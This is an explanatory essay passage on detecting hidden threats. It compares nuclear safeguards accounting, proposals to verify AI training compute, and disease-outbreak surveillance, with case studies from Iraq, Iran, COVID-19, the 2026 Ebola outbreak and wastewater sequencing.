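Taking one bomb's worth of material barely changes the chance of an alarm. Lyman, a long-standing critic of plutonium reprocessing, argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as airports have since the attacks of 11 September 2001. This would help little at Rokkasho, where a 95% chance of detecting an 8 kg diversion would require alarms in about 94% of the years in which nothing was missing.

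More frequent balances would help more. Only about 144 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in a week, so a weekly balance could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore try to estimate the material inside while the plant is running, which is less accurate. Even with weekly balances, a state could take 150 grams a week, far too little for the balances to detect, and have a significant quantity within about a year.

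These percentages cover accounting alone. Anyone removing plutonium would also have to get past the agency's cameras and container seals, which makes theft harder than the table suggests. But a broken seal or a gap in a recording does not show whether any material is missing, so inspectors have to measure it again.

An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, tested whether the accounts could detect a real loss. A pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The leak had lasted eight months when the accounting staff noticed an anomaly in March 2005, and confirming the cause took another month. The staff still did better than the safety instruments, several of which were not working. But the European inspectorate responsible for the plant aimed to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within one month, and Lyman found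 no sign that its inspectors noticed the loss before the accounting staff did.

Explaining a shortfall can take even longer than finding one. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994, much of it powder stuck inside the equipment. After spending $100 million to clean and replace the equipment, the operator announced in late 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. In 2003 Japan acknowledged a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which had opened in 1977. The IAEA attributed it to poor measurement and remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. This is probably right, since much of the plutonium seems to have gone into waste that is hard to measure, but the agency could not have given that reassurance within a month.

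### Iraq's undeclared programme

A state's nuclear accounts can balance while it makes bomb material in undeclared facilities. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, then ran a secret weapons programme for about a decade that inspectors did not find. Thome (1992), who worked on the IAEA team that later investigated the programme, recalls that the agency knew only what it had learned from visiting declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) reports that much of the secret work took place in other buildings at the same centre.

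Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only after the country had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site, document or person. Iraq's first declaration, made that month, left out its electromagnetic uranium enrichment plants and its weapons development sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors responded by making unannounced visits and wiping surfaces to check for particles of nuclear material. By the summer, Iraq had begun to admit to parts of the programme.

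Iraq had also found a weakness in the inspection timetable. It held safeguarded highly enriched uranium as fuel for research reactors. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert this fuel after a routine inspection in November 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. An IAEA document gives April 1991 as their target for turning the uranium into metal. With two inspections a year, the next was due around May. Air raids in January stopped the work, which was already behind schedule, so nobody knows whether Iraq would have finished before the next inspection.

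In response, the IAEA began to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to provide more information and let inspectors visit more places. Baute, who directed the agency's Iraq office, argues that with these powers inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. This is plausible for buildings next to those they already visited, but less clear for remote sites, where inspectors would first have needed a reason to look.

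The protocol is voluntary. In June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. Allison and Herzog describe it as typical of how detection improves in bursts after a crisis, while commercial technology that could help a state build a bomb improves continuously.

### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors knew about the material and then lost track of it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records. If the whole stock was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran would probably want to enrich it further for a weapon, since uranium for weapons is usually enriched to about 90%.

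Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

Inspectors have seen none of the highly enriched uranium since the first attacks. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. In June, the IAEA's board voted 21 to 3 to demand a full account (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026). It referred Iran to the Security Council in September. By November,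 Iran had let inspectors visit only the Bushehr power plant since the February attacks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Seventeen months had passed, against a goal of one month for this kind of material. The agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that allows inspectors to rely on earlier measurements. Without it, they have to find and measure all the material again. If the bombing buried or scattered some of the uranium, they may never be able to account for all of it.

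None of this shows that Iran has diverted the uranium, which may all still be in the tunnels. But without access, inspectors cannot tell whether it is in storage or being used in a bomb programme. When Iraq went without inspections from the end of 1998 to 2002, according to Baute, governments relied on worst-case readings of weak intelligence, and satellite images were not nearly good enough to correct them.

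The attacks have also made inspections harder to restore, because a government that expects air strikes to follow an inspection report has less reason to let inspectors in. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* points out that military action has followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover.

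### Counting compute

Computing power is the proposed counterpart to plutonium for AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. Proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA often rely on these features.

For the language models in common use, a standard approximation of training compute is

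$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Processing each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ but below the $10^{26}$ in US state laws. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ counts only those.)

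The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before the model exists, but it is a much weaker warning than a missing significant quantity of nuclear material. This is because the 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on the physics and manufacture of bombs, and the compute thresholds have no such basis.

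#### What outsiders can see

Suppose that a developer wants to reach $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days, with chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second and spend 40% of that capacity on useful work:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 29{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The computing equipment would draw about 40 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. That is as much as a small town uses, and it would be hard to hide from an electricity company.

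Outsiders can estimate the total supply of chips from manufacturers' sales. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. The group also estimates how much power the chips in data centres use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. In September 2026 it listed Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing.

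The 100-day run would take up about 4% of a site that size. If the whole site worked on it at the same efficiency, it would be done in a little over four days. Satellite images can show that somebody has built the capacity to train a frontier model, often months before the site opens, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors at Rokkasho have a similar problem, because the amount that matters is a small fraction of what passes through the plant, but they can go back and weigh the plutonium. Arithmetic operations leave no closing stock to measure.

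#### Checking what the chips did

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how developers use their chips. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory (the values set by training). Developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and check that they matched the declared runs, repeating short stretches of the training where necessary. Someone would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that developers could not train on a hidden stock.

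The statistics are much kinder than at a reprocessing plant, because chips are separate objects, like fuel assemblies. If an undeclared run used 1% of the chips at a site, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

This assumes that the fingerprints are still there and that nobody has tampered with them, which is a strong assumption when the owner physically controls the chip. It also assumes that inspectors know about all the chips. Otherwise they could get a perfect result at every declared site and still miss the run, as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment plants.

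A simpler check covers only a chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes timing how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip is at most 500 km away if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less. This could expose a chip smuggled to another continent, but not what it was computing.

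### Where the comparison breaks down

Even a perfect count of compute would become less informative each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range: five to 14 months). At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ in four years, well below both the European and the American thresholds. An equivalent change for plutonium would reduce the significant quantity from 8 kg to 125 grams.

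The largest training runs would still be visible, but developers a few years behind could reach the same dangerous capability with a cluster too small to attract attention. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover even more harmless models, so a regulator would need another way to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, such as testing what they can do.

Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run by giving it tools, better instructions and more time to reason, or by training it further on a narrow task. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, found that most of the improvements they studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Where these involved further training, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The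 European and Californian rules count some later training towards their thresholds, but such small additions make little difference to the total, and better instructions and tools may add nothing to it.

The most serious difference is that people can copy a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than the original training did. The theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant with 8 kg less, even if its instruments are too crude to show it, but a developer whose frontier model weights are copied still has them, and nothing is missing from its accounts of chips and operations.

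## Spotting outbreaks from clinics, news reports and rumours

Nobody can keep accounts of a virus either, because it copies itself and has no owner to declare it to an inspector. Health departments instead look for the people it makes ill, using two streams of information. In the routine stream, clinics and laboratories count cases of listed diseases and send the totals to the health ministry, usually every week. The other stream is event-based surveillance, the search for outbreaks in news, rumours and informal reports.

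Routine case counts are good at detecting a rise in a familiar disease, but much worse at detecting the arrival of a new one. Suppose that clinics in a district normally treat 400 people a week for malaria. Chance alone would move that total up or down by about 20 (the square root of 400), so the ministry investigates when the total passes 440, two standard deviations above normal. One week, 15 people catch a haemorrhagic fever, and nurses who have no test for it record them as malaria cases. The total comes to 415, too low to trigger an investigation. Real counts also vary with the rains and the supply of tests, which makes 15 extra cases even easier to miss.

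Event-based surveillance tries to collect signs of an outbreak that people can notice without statistics, such as several funerals in the same street. The source can be anyone. In 1995, a bishop raised the alarm about Ebola in the Congolese city of Kikwit, as allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026) recalls. The World Health Organization (WHO) has long estimated that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources.

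### From a rumour to a laboratory result

A local radio station might report that three nurses at a rural hospital have died within a week. Software that scans news sites and social media would pick up the story, translate it, group it with other versions of it, and tag it with a place and a possible disease. The software also discards reports that only look relevant, such as one about an "outbreak" of violence.

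An analyst then reads the remaining reports. Three dead nurses would stand out because they suggest a disease that passes from patients to staff. The analyst checks whether other sources report the same thing and whether a known local disease could explain it. If the report still looks worrying, WHO asks the country to verify it through the office its government has designated under the International Health Regulations. The government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.

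The health ministry calls the district, which sends a team to examine patients, list the patients' contacts and take samples. A laboratory then tests the samples to try to identify the disease. Until it succeeds, officials have no diagnosis for the suspicious cluster of deaths.

The World Economic Forum's *Outbreak Readiness and Business Impact* (2019) put WHO's monthly load at about 7,000 signals, which led to 300 follow-ups, 30 investigations and ten full risk assessments. Only about one signal in 230 led to an investigation. A system can set a very low alarm threshold at the start because reading a news story takes a minute, whereas sending a team into a remote district takes days and a vehicle.

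ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, began in 1994 as an email list for publishing early reports of possible outbreaks. Subscribers send in reports, and specialist moderators select the plausible ones, add comments and publish them. In February 2003, ProMED published a reader's question about rumoured deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. This was one of the first notices outside China of the disease later named SARS. Moderators can publish a question without waiting for a government to confirm an outbreak, which makes the list fast, but some of its reports turn out to be false alarms.

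WHO's own system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), uses AI to scan thousands of public sources, including ProMED. Canada's GPHIN network pioneered this method in the 1990s. By October 2026, more than 125 WHO member states and 30 regional and international organisations were using EIOS, according to a WHO statement carried by allAfrica. That figure measures access, and a ministry with an account can still have nobody free to read the results, or no vehicle to send when a report looks serious.

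### How fast is fast enough?

Frieden and colleagues proposed a common standard, the 7-1-7 target, in *The Lancet* in 2021. Under it, a country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of when it emerges, notify the public health authorities within one more day, and complete the early steps of a response within another seven. Those steps include starting an investigation, getting a laboratory result, and isolating and treating patients.

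Bochner and colleagues (2023) measured performance against this target in 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Health workers detected 54% of the events in time, notified the authorities in time in 71%, and completed the early response in time in 49%. They met all three parts of the target in only 27% of events. This is still higher than the 19% or so expected if the three parts were independent, so events that met one part tended to meet the others.

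These figures probably overstate the countries' performance somewhat, because the sample could not include outbreaks that nobody noticed. They also depend on when an outbreak "emerged", which investigators have to work out afterwards, and finding one earlier patient can change the result from a success to a failure.

WHO has since set a much more ambitious goal. On 12 October 2026 its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, a centre in Berlin that runs EIOS, launched a strategy under which, by 2030, every country should be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance (Down To Earth, 2026). This is impossible for many diseases if the 24 hours start at the first infection. Someone infected with the virus behind the 2026 Ebola outbreak, for example, feels well for two to 21 days. The goal makes more sense if the 24 hours start when a health worker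 could first notice something, but a country could then meet it and still detect the virus weeks after the first infection.

### COVID-19, day by day

The earliest COVID-19 patient whose illness researchers have dated with some confidence was a seafood seller at the Huanan market in Wuhan. She fell ill on about 11 December 2019, according to Michael Worobey's reconstruction in *Science* (2021). Other people fell ill over the next two weeks, but pneumonia is common in winter and no doctor had reported a cluster.

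On 24 December doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent fluid from a patient's lungs to a commercial laboratory in Guangzhou for genetic sequencing. On 26 December Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital, examined an elderly couple with unusual lung scans. She asked to scan their son, who had no symptoms, and found the same pattern. On 27 December she reported the family and a worker from the market to her hospital, which told the district health authorities. At about the same time, the Guangzhou laboratory told Wuhan Central Hospital that its patient had a new coronavirus.

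By 29 December Zhang's hospital had seven such patients, and city and provincial officials began to investigate. On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies leaked onto social media within hours. A ProMED editor saw the reports and published a request for information just before midnight in New York, which was early afternoon on 31 December in Wuhan.

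The same day, the commission announced 27 cases, seven of them severe. According to WHO's timeline of the pandemic, its office in China found this statement on the commission's website, and EIOS picked up the ProMED report. On 1 January and again on 2 January, WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information. They replied on 3 January with details of 44 patients. WHO published its first outbreak notice on 5 January, and Chinese scientists identified the new coronavirus by 7 January. Researchers posted its genome publicly on 11 January, which let laboratories elsewhere design tests.

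Event-based surveillance worked quickly here once there were reports to find. The leaked notices reached readers around the world within a day, and the public announcement came only four days after Zhang's report. Most of the delay came earlier, in the 16 days between the seafood seller's illness and that report. The outbreak finally came to light because a doctor scanned a healthy man. A joint study by WHO and China later identified 174 people who had fallen ill in December, more than six times the number in the first announcement.

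### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The largest recent test of outbreak detection went much worse. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease in Ituri, a north-eastern province where armed groups are fighting. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of Zaire, the best-known Ebola virus. There is no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo.

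WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the country by 17 November. Nine days later the count had reached 12,021 cases and 5,904 deaths, according to Reuters' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. Only the West African epidemic of 2014–16 was larger. Health workers had been following just 15% of new patients as known contacts of earlier patients, so they were still missing many chains of infection six months after the declaration.

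*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) uses official documents to reconstruct the last weeks before the declaration. The table combines its dates with later accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January or February | The outbreak probably begins near Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town |
| 30 March | Fear is already widespread in Mongbwalu after a series of deaths |
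| 24 April | A health worker falls ill; officials later treat this as the first known case |
| 30 April | A laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tests the first samples for Ebola and finds nothing |
| 5 May | WHO's country office finds social media reports of unexplained deaths |
| 8 May | Health officials issue a formal alert |
| 13 May | A rapid response team investigates in Mongbwalu and nearby Rwampara |
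| 14 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa finds an Ebola virus other than Zaire in eight of 13 samples |
| 15 May | Sequencing results identify Bundibugyo, and the government declares an outbreak |

The entry for 30 March comes from a Congolese Red Cross report quoted in DW's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months*. The Red Cross wrote the report on 16 May, so it shows what residents already feared in March, but not that anyone outside the area had heard about it at the time. DW also cautions that nobody can confirm that Bundibugyo caused all of these deaths.

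Genetic sequencing and interviews both put the start of the outbreak even earlier. In August, WHO officials said that sequencing pointed to February (Same Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). Researchers who interviewed about 100 people around Mongbwalu, including coffin makers and cemetery guards, dated the start to January. They looked for households where at least two people had died within 21 days with matching symptoms, and checked doctors' notes, photographs and WhatsApp messages. They found more than 500 suspected cases between mid-January and 15 May, and traced one chain of infection to a woman who died on 25 January after vomiting blood (Tasamba, 2026, *Study suggests Congo's Ebola outbreak began months before detection*).

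Nobody could test those 500 people, so some may have had other diseases. But the sequencing doesn't depend on the interviews and gives nearly the same result, so it seems safe to say that the virus spread for about three months before WHO heard of it.

The outbreak's 7-1-7 score depends almost entirely on which of these dates is right. Counted from the health worker's illness on 24 April, detection took 11 days and the formal alert another three, both missing their targets, but not by much. Counted from the death on 25 January, detection took 100 days.

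### What caused the delay?

The failed Ebola tests added to the delay but can't explain most of it, although news coverage in May concentrated on them. Laboratory staff in Bunia tested their first samples 95 days after the death on 25 January, and the Kinshasa laboratory found the virus 14 days after that.

#### The test

Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the national laboratory, said that GeneXpert, the machine used for most Ebola testing in the country, could not detect the species that was circulating (WXXI News, *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough*, 2026). In its first notice on the outbreak, WHO (2026) reported that all 20 samples from Rwampara had tested negative on GeneXpert. If the laboratory in Bunia had used a test that also detected this species, it might have identified the virus on 30 April, two weeks sooner. This assumes that the first samples came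 from people with the disease, which is likely but not certain.

The negative results also misled people. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Akande, Bright and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may have made doctors less likely to suspect Ebola and more likely to suspect diseases such as malaria. Reuters' *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected, sources say* reports that the Bunia laboratory set the negative samples aside. Muyembe said that its staff should have sent them to Kinshasa at once.

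#### Transport

The first two samples that the Kinshasa laboratory sequenced were taken on 3 and 7 May and arrived on 14 May, according to allAfrica, so they spent 11 and seven days waiting or travelling. They arrived at 17°C instead of 4°C, and were so small that the laboratory could run only a limited number of tests. Its staff tried three testing platforms and worked until four in the morning. Sequencing itself took only 16 hours. WHO (2026) lists the fighting in Ituri among the obstacles to moving samples.

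The days spent on transport are already included in the two weeks attributed to the test, so adding the two delays together would count those days twice. A suitable test in Bunia would have made the journey unnecessary. Even without one, prompt transport could have produced an answer from the late April samples in the first days of May, and the unsuitable test would have mattered much less.

#### Suspicion and verification

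WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, put much of the blame on low suspicion among health workers. Africa CDC called it "critically low" and noted that even a health worker's death had not prompted quick confirmation. WHO described a "four-week" gap between the first known patient's symptoms and the laboratory result, although the dates it gives are 19 days apart.

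Early symptoms of Ebola look like those of malaria or flu, which makes the doctors' mistake understandable. The health minister, Roger Kamba, said that residents took the deaths for a mystical illness and so did not alert the authorities. Mourners touched the bodies of the dead, which are highly contagious.

The authorities were also slow to verify the first signal, according to WHO's risk assessment *Bundibugyo virus disease, DRC (with exportation to Uganda)* (2026). The response team started work in Mongbwalu eight days after WHO saw the reports on social media. In its recommendations of 22 May, WHO asked the affected countries to investigate every alert within 24 hours.

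#### Cuts in aid

The effect of aid cuts is the hardest to measure. The United States closed its development agency, USAID, in 2025, and Akande and colleagues cite a 21% fall in global health aid in a single year, caused mainly by a 67% drop in American contributions. Oxfam said the cuts had left the country "blind" to Ebola and delayed detection by several weeks. *The cost of blind spots* also uses the outbreak as an example of what the closure did to disease surveillance.

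WHO has been more cautious. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on 20 May that it was too early to tell whether the cuts had contributed (Khaleej Times, *WHO says Ebola risk high regionally, low worldwide*, 2026). WHO did not quantify the effect in its notices that month.

The aid cuts cannot explain why the main test covered only one species, because the test was already that limited when aid was plentiful. But they could well have mattered during the first three months, when trained local staff might have reported the deaths. Oxfam's figure of several weeks is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown which lost post or programme would have caught the outbreak.

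#### The missing first link

People in Mongbwalu knew that something was wrong long before WHO did. A former mayor spoke of six to eight deaths a day before local officials alerted the health authorities. Muyembe listed those who should have passed on the news, including community health workers, nurses, churches, the intelligence agency and members of parliament. He asked what members of parliament were for if 80 people could die without their hearing of it. EIOS can scan thousands of sources, but it can't detect deaths that none of them mention.

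Analysts did pick up other signals in the region. BEACON, an event-based system run from Boston University, logged four reports of possible haemorrhagic fever between 9 March and 22 April, in two Congolese provinces and in Burundi and South Sudan. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* points out that initial tests were negative in three of them and the results of the fourth were unresolved. None of the reports came from Ituri, and Kasaï, one of the Congolese provinces, is on the other side of the country. An analyst in March would have seen a few scattered clusters in a region where fevers are common, even though the pattern looks like a warning in hindsight. The useful lesson is probably just that an unexplained cluster should stay under investigation after a negative test.

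### What a negative test should have meant

GeneXpert detects short stretches of genetic material from a particular virus. This makes it very unlikely to give a positive result for anything other than the Zaire virus, but it gives no signal for a related virus whose sequence differs at those points. Akande and colleagues stress that the test worked as its makers intended. The error was to treat a negative result for the Zaire virus as ruling out every kind of Ebola.

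There was a reason to stock this test, since the Zaire virus had caused 15 of the 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bundibugyo had caused the other. Suppose an official hears about a cluster of people with fever and bleeding, several of them health workers, and puts the chance of some form of Ebola at 80%. The middle column below divides that 80% in proportion to past outbreaks. If the test never misses the Zaire virus, negative results rule it out, and the probabilities of the remaining possibilities have to be scaled up to total 100%.

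| Possible cause | Before the test | After negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Zaire virus | 75% | 0% |
| Bundibugyo virus | 5% | 20% |
| Something other than Ebola | 20% | 80% |

The chance of Ebola falls from 80% to 20%, which gives the official some reason for relief, but the chance of Bundibugyo quadruples. A negative result is equally likely with Bundibugyo and malaria, so it doesn't change how likely one is relative to the other. The 80% starting estimate is an assumption. A more doubtful official would end up with a lower figure, but the chance of Bundibugyo would still rise. A one-in-five chance of an Ebola virus with no vaccine is enough reason to send the samples to Kinshasa on the next plane.

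The same thing had happened when Bundibugyo first appeared, in Uganda in 2007. *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses* reports that highly sensitive tests for the Zaire, Sudan and Marburg viruses came back negative. Laboratories found signs of an Ebola infection only with broader tests for antigens and antibodies, then used a test for the whole virus family to obtain part of the genome. The first miss was hard to avoid because the species was new, but by 2026 the virus had been in the scientific literature for nearly two decades.

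Akande and colleagues attribute the gap largely to money. The West African epidemic created a large market for Zaire tests, while the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks were small. One database of research projects lists 94 products for Ebola and related viruses, none of them specifically for Bundibugyo. Suitable tests existed, and the Kinshasa laboratory used them in May, but there were none where people first fell ill. On 2 July, 48 days after the declaration, WHO gave its first emergency-use approval to a test that could tell all the dangerous Ebola species apart.

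Akande and colleagues argue that adding a Bundibugyo cartridge to every clinic would still leave clinics unable to detect the next neglected species. They recommend tests that cover a whole family of viruses, or all the common causes of a set of symptoms, with sequencing at regional laboratories for cases that remain unexplained. Such tests cost more, and clinics will use them only if they also help with everyday illnesses. A cheaper measure is a standing rule that samples from an unexplained cluster of deaths go to a better laboratory whenever the local test is negative. This could have worked with the equipment already in Bunia.

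Even a broad test needs a list of pathogens to look for. In the cluster that BEACON logged in Burundi, 35 people had fallen ill and five had died. Laboratories tested for the main viruses in the Ebola family and for more than 200 pathogens, and found none of them. They were still waiting for the results of metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so nobody has to guess the cause first.

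## Finding unknown pathogens in air, sewage and travellers

Case counts and news scanning depend on somebody falling ill and somebody else noticing. But infected people leave traces of a pathogen in sewage and on nasal swabs, sometimes before they see a doctor, and an attacker might release the pathogen into the air. Several governments now test for such traces. Most tests look for a virus that officials chose in advance, and finding an unexpected one is much harder.

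### Testing sewage for known viruses

An automatic sampler at a treatment plant typically collects a little sewage at intervals over 24 hours. One sample covers everybody connected to the sewer, including people who never visit a clinic. A laboratory extracts the genetic material and runs PCR, a reaction that makes millions of copies of one chosen stretch of a genome if it is present. *Sewage detectives* (2026), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), describes four years of polio monitoring across England.

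There is fairly good evidence that wastewater testing gives early warning of measles. *Measles RNA detection in wastewater solids* (2026) reports on six months of testing at 147 American treatment plants. Only 63 of 11,598 samples were positive, but the odds of a measles case in the next seven days were about 16 times higher after a positive sample. In Luna County, New Mexico, residents began to fall ill 12 days after the virus showed up in sewage, according to CIDRAP's *Look to the sewers* (2026). Chaves County also had a positive sample, but no cases followed, and an infectious person may have just passed through. The tests also miss households with septic tanks.

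PCR on sewage has the same weakness as the Ebola test in Ituri. In February 2026 Wisconsin recorded two unrelated measles cases, and the American Hospital Association reports that sewage testing detected only one. The other patient had a strain that caused 5% to 10% of American measles cases in 2025, and laboratories had to modify the test to detect it.

A correct result can also mislead. In 2024, while H5N1 bird flu was spreading among American dairy cows, several sites suddenly found H5 flu in their sewage, and health departments launched costly investigations. The test could not show whether the virus came from a person or a cow. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) reports that it had come from milk-processing plants and from farm vehicles whose wash water drained into the sewer.

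Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* that the detections were still useful as an early sign of how far the virus had spread through dairy herds. Researchers at ETH Zürich are working on tools to distinguish fragments of a bird virus from fragments of a virus that can attach to human cells. Tanja Stadler, who leads the group, expects the tools to take two to six years, according to Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna för nästa pandemi i Sverige*.

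### Swabbing arriving passengers

Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026) that a detection system should oversample the groups most likely to be infected and doesn't need a representative sample of the population. International travellers are an obvious choice, since they can carry a virus between continents within a day.

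The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a traveller programme since 2021, and more than a million people have volunteered for it. *US Air Travel Biosurveillance Program Surpasses 1 Million Participants* (2026) describes the procedure at the programme's nine airport locations. Each volunteer takes two nasal swabs, and the laboratory pools one of them with other people's. If the pool tests positive by PCR, the laboratory tests the individual swabs and sequences the positive ones. The programme also collects waste from aircraft toilets, from single planes or from the triturator, where lavatory trucks empty their tanks.

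The programme has found new variants early. On 27 June 2025 it made the first US detection of the coronavirus variant BA.3.2, in a traveller from the Netherlands. The variant was first detected in an American patient's clinical sample more than six months later, on 5 January 2026, according to *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*. Laboratories now sequence few patients' samples, which probably explains part of that lead. By February, sewage monitoring had found the variant in 132 samples from 25 states, while clinics had found it in five patients.

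These successes all involved relatives of viruses that the PCR tests already covered. A swab from someone carrying an entirely new virus would test negative, so the laboratory would not sequence it.

### Reading everything in the sample

Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample. The machine produces millions or billions of short fragments, called reads, and software compares them with the genomes of known organisms. In sewage, the great majority come from bacteria. The number that come from a particular virus is, on average:

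$$\text{virus reads} = \text{total reads} \times \text{virus's share of the genetic material}$$

A virus's share of the sequencing reads rises in proportion to the number of people infected. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated this share in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by comparing sequencing data with local infection rates. Several of them worked at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now part of the non-profit SecureBio. In the most favourable of three American datasets, the coronavirus behind COVID-19 accounted for $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ of the reads when 1% of the population caught it in a week. A billion reads would then include about 240 from the virus.

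Grimm and colleagues treat a virus as detected once 100 of its reads have accumulated. If the laboratory sequences the same amount every week, the percentage of people infected by then is

$$\frac{100}{\text{reads per week} \times \text{share at 1\%}} = \frac{100}{10^9 \times 2.4 \times 10^{-7}} \approx 0.42\%$$

In a city of a million people, that is about 4,200 infections. The table repeats the calculation for all three datasets. It uses a price of $1,000 per billion reads, the upper limit that the Nucleic Acid Observatory gave in 2025.

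| Source of the sewage | Virus's share at 1% infected per week | Infected at detection, 1 billion reads a week ($52,000 a year) | Infected at detection, 10 billion reads a week ($520,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.42% | 0.04% |
| Southern California | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Ohio | $3.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | Never | 26% |

The same virus is about 600 times harder to find in the Ohio data than in the Bay Area data. Grimm and colleagues suspect differences in the sewers and in how each laboratory prepared its samples. This variation matters more than the price of sequencing, because a city that doesn't measure what share of its own sequencing reads come from the virus could misjudge how much sequencing it needs by a factor of hundreds.

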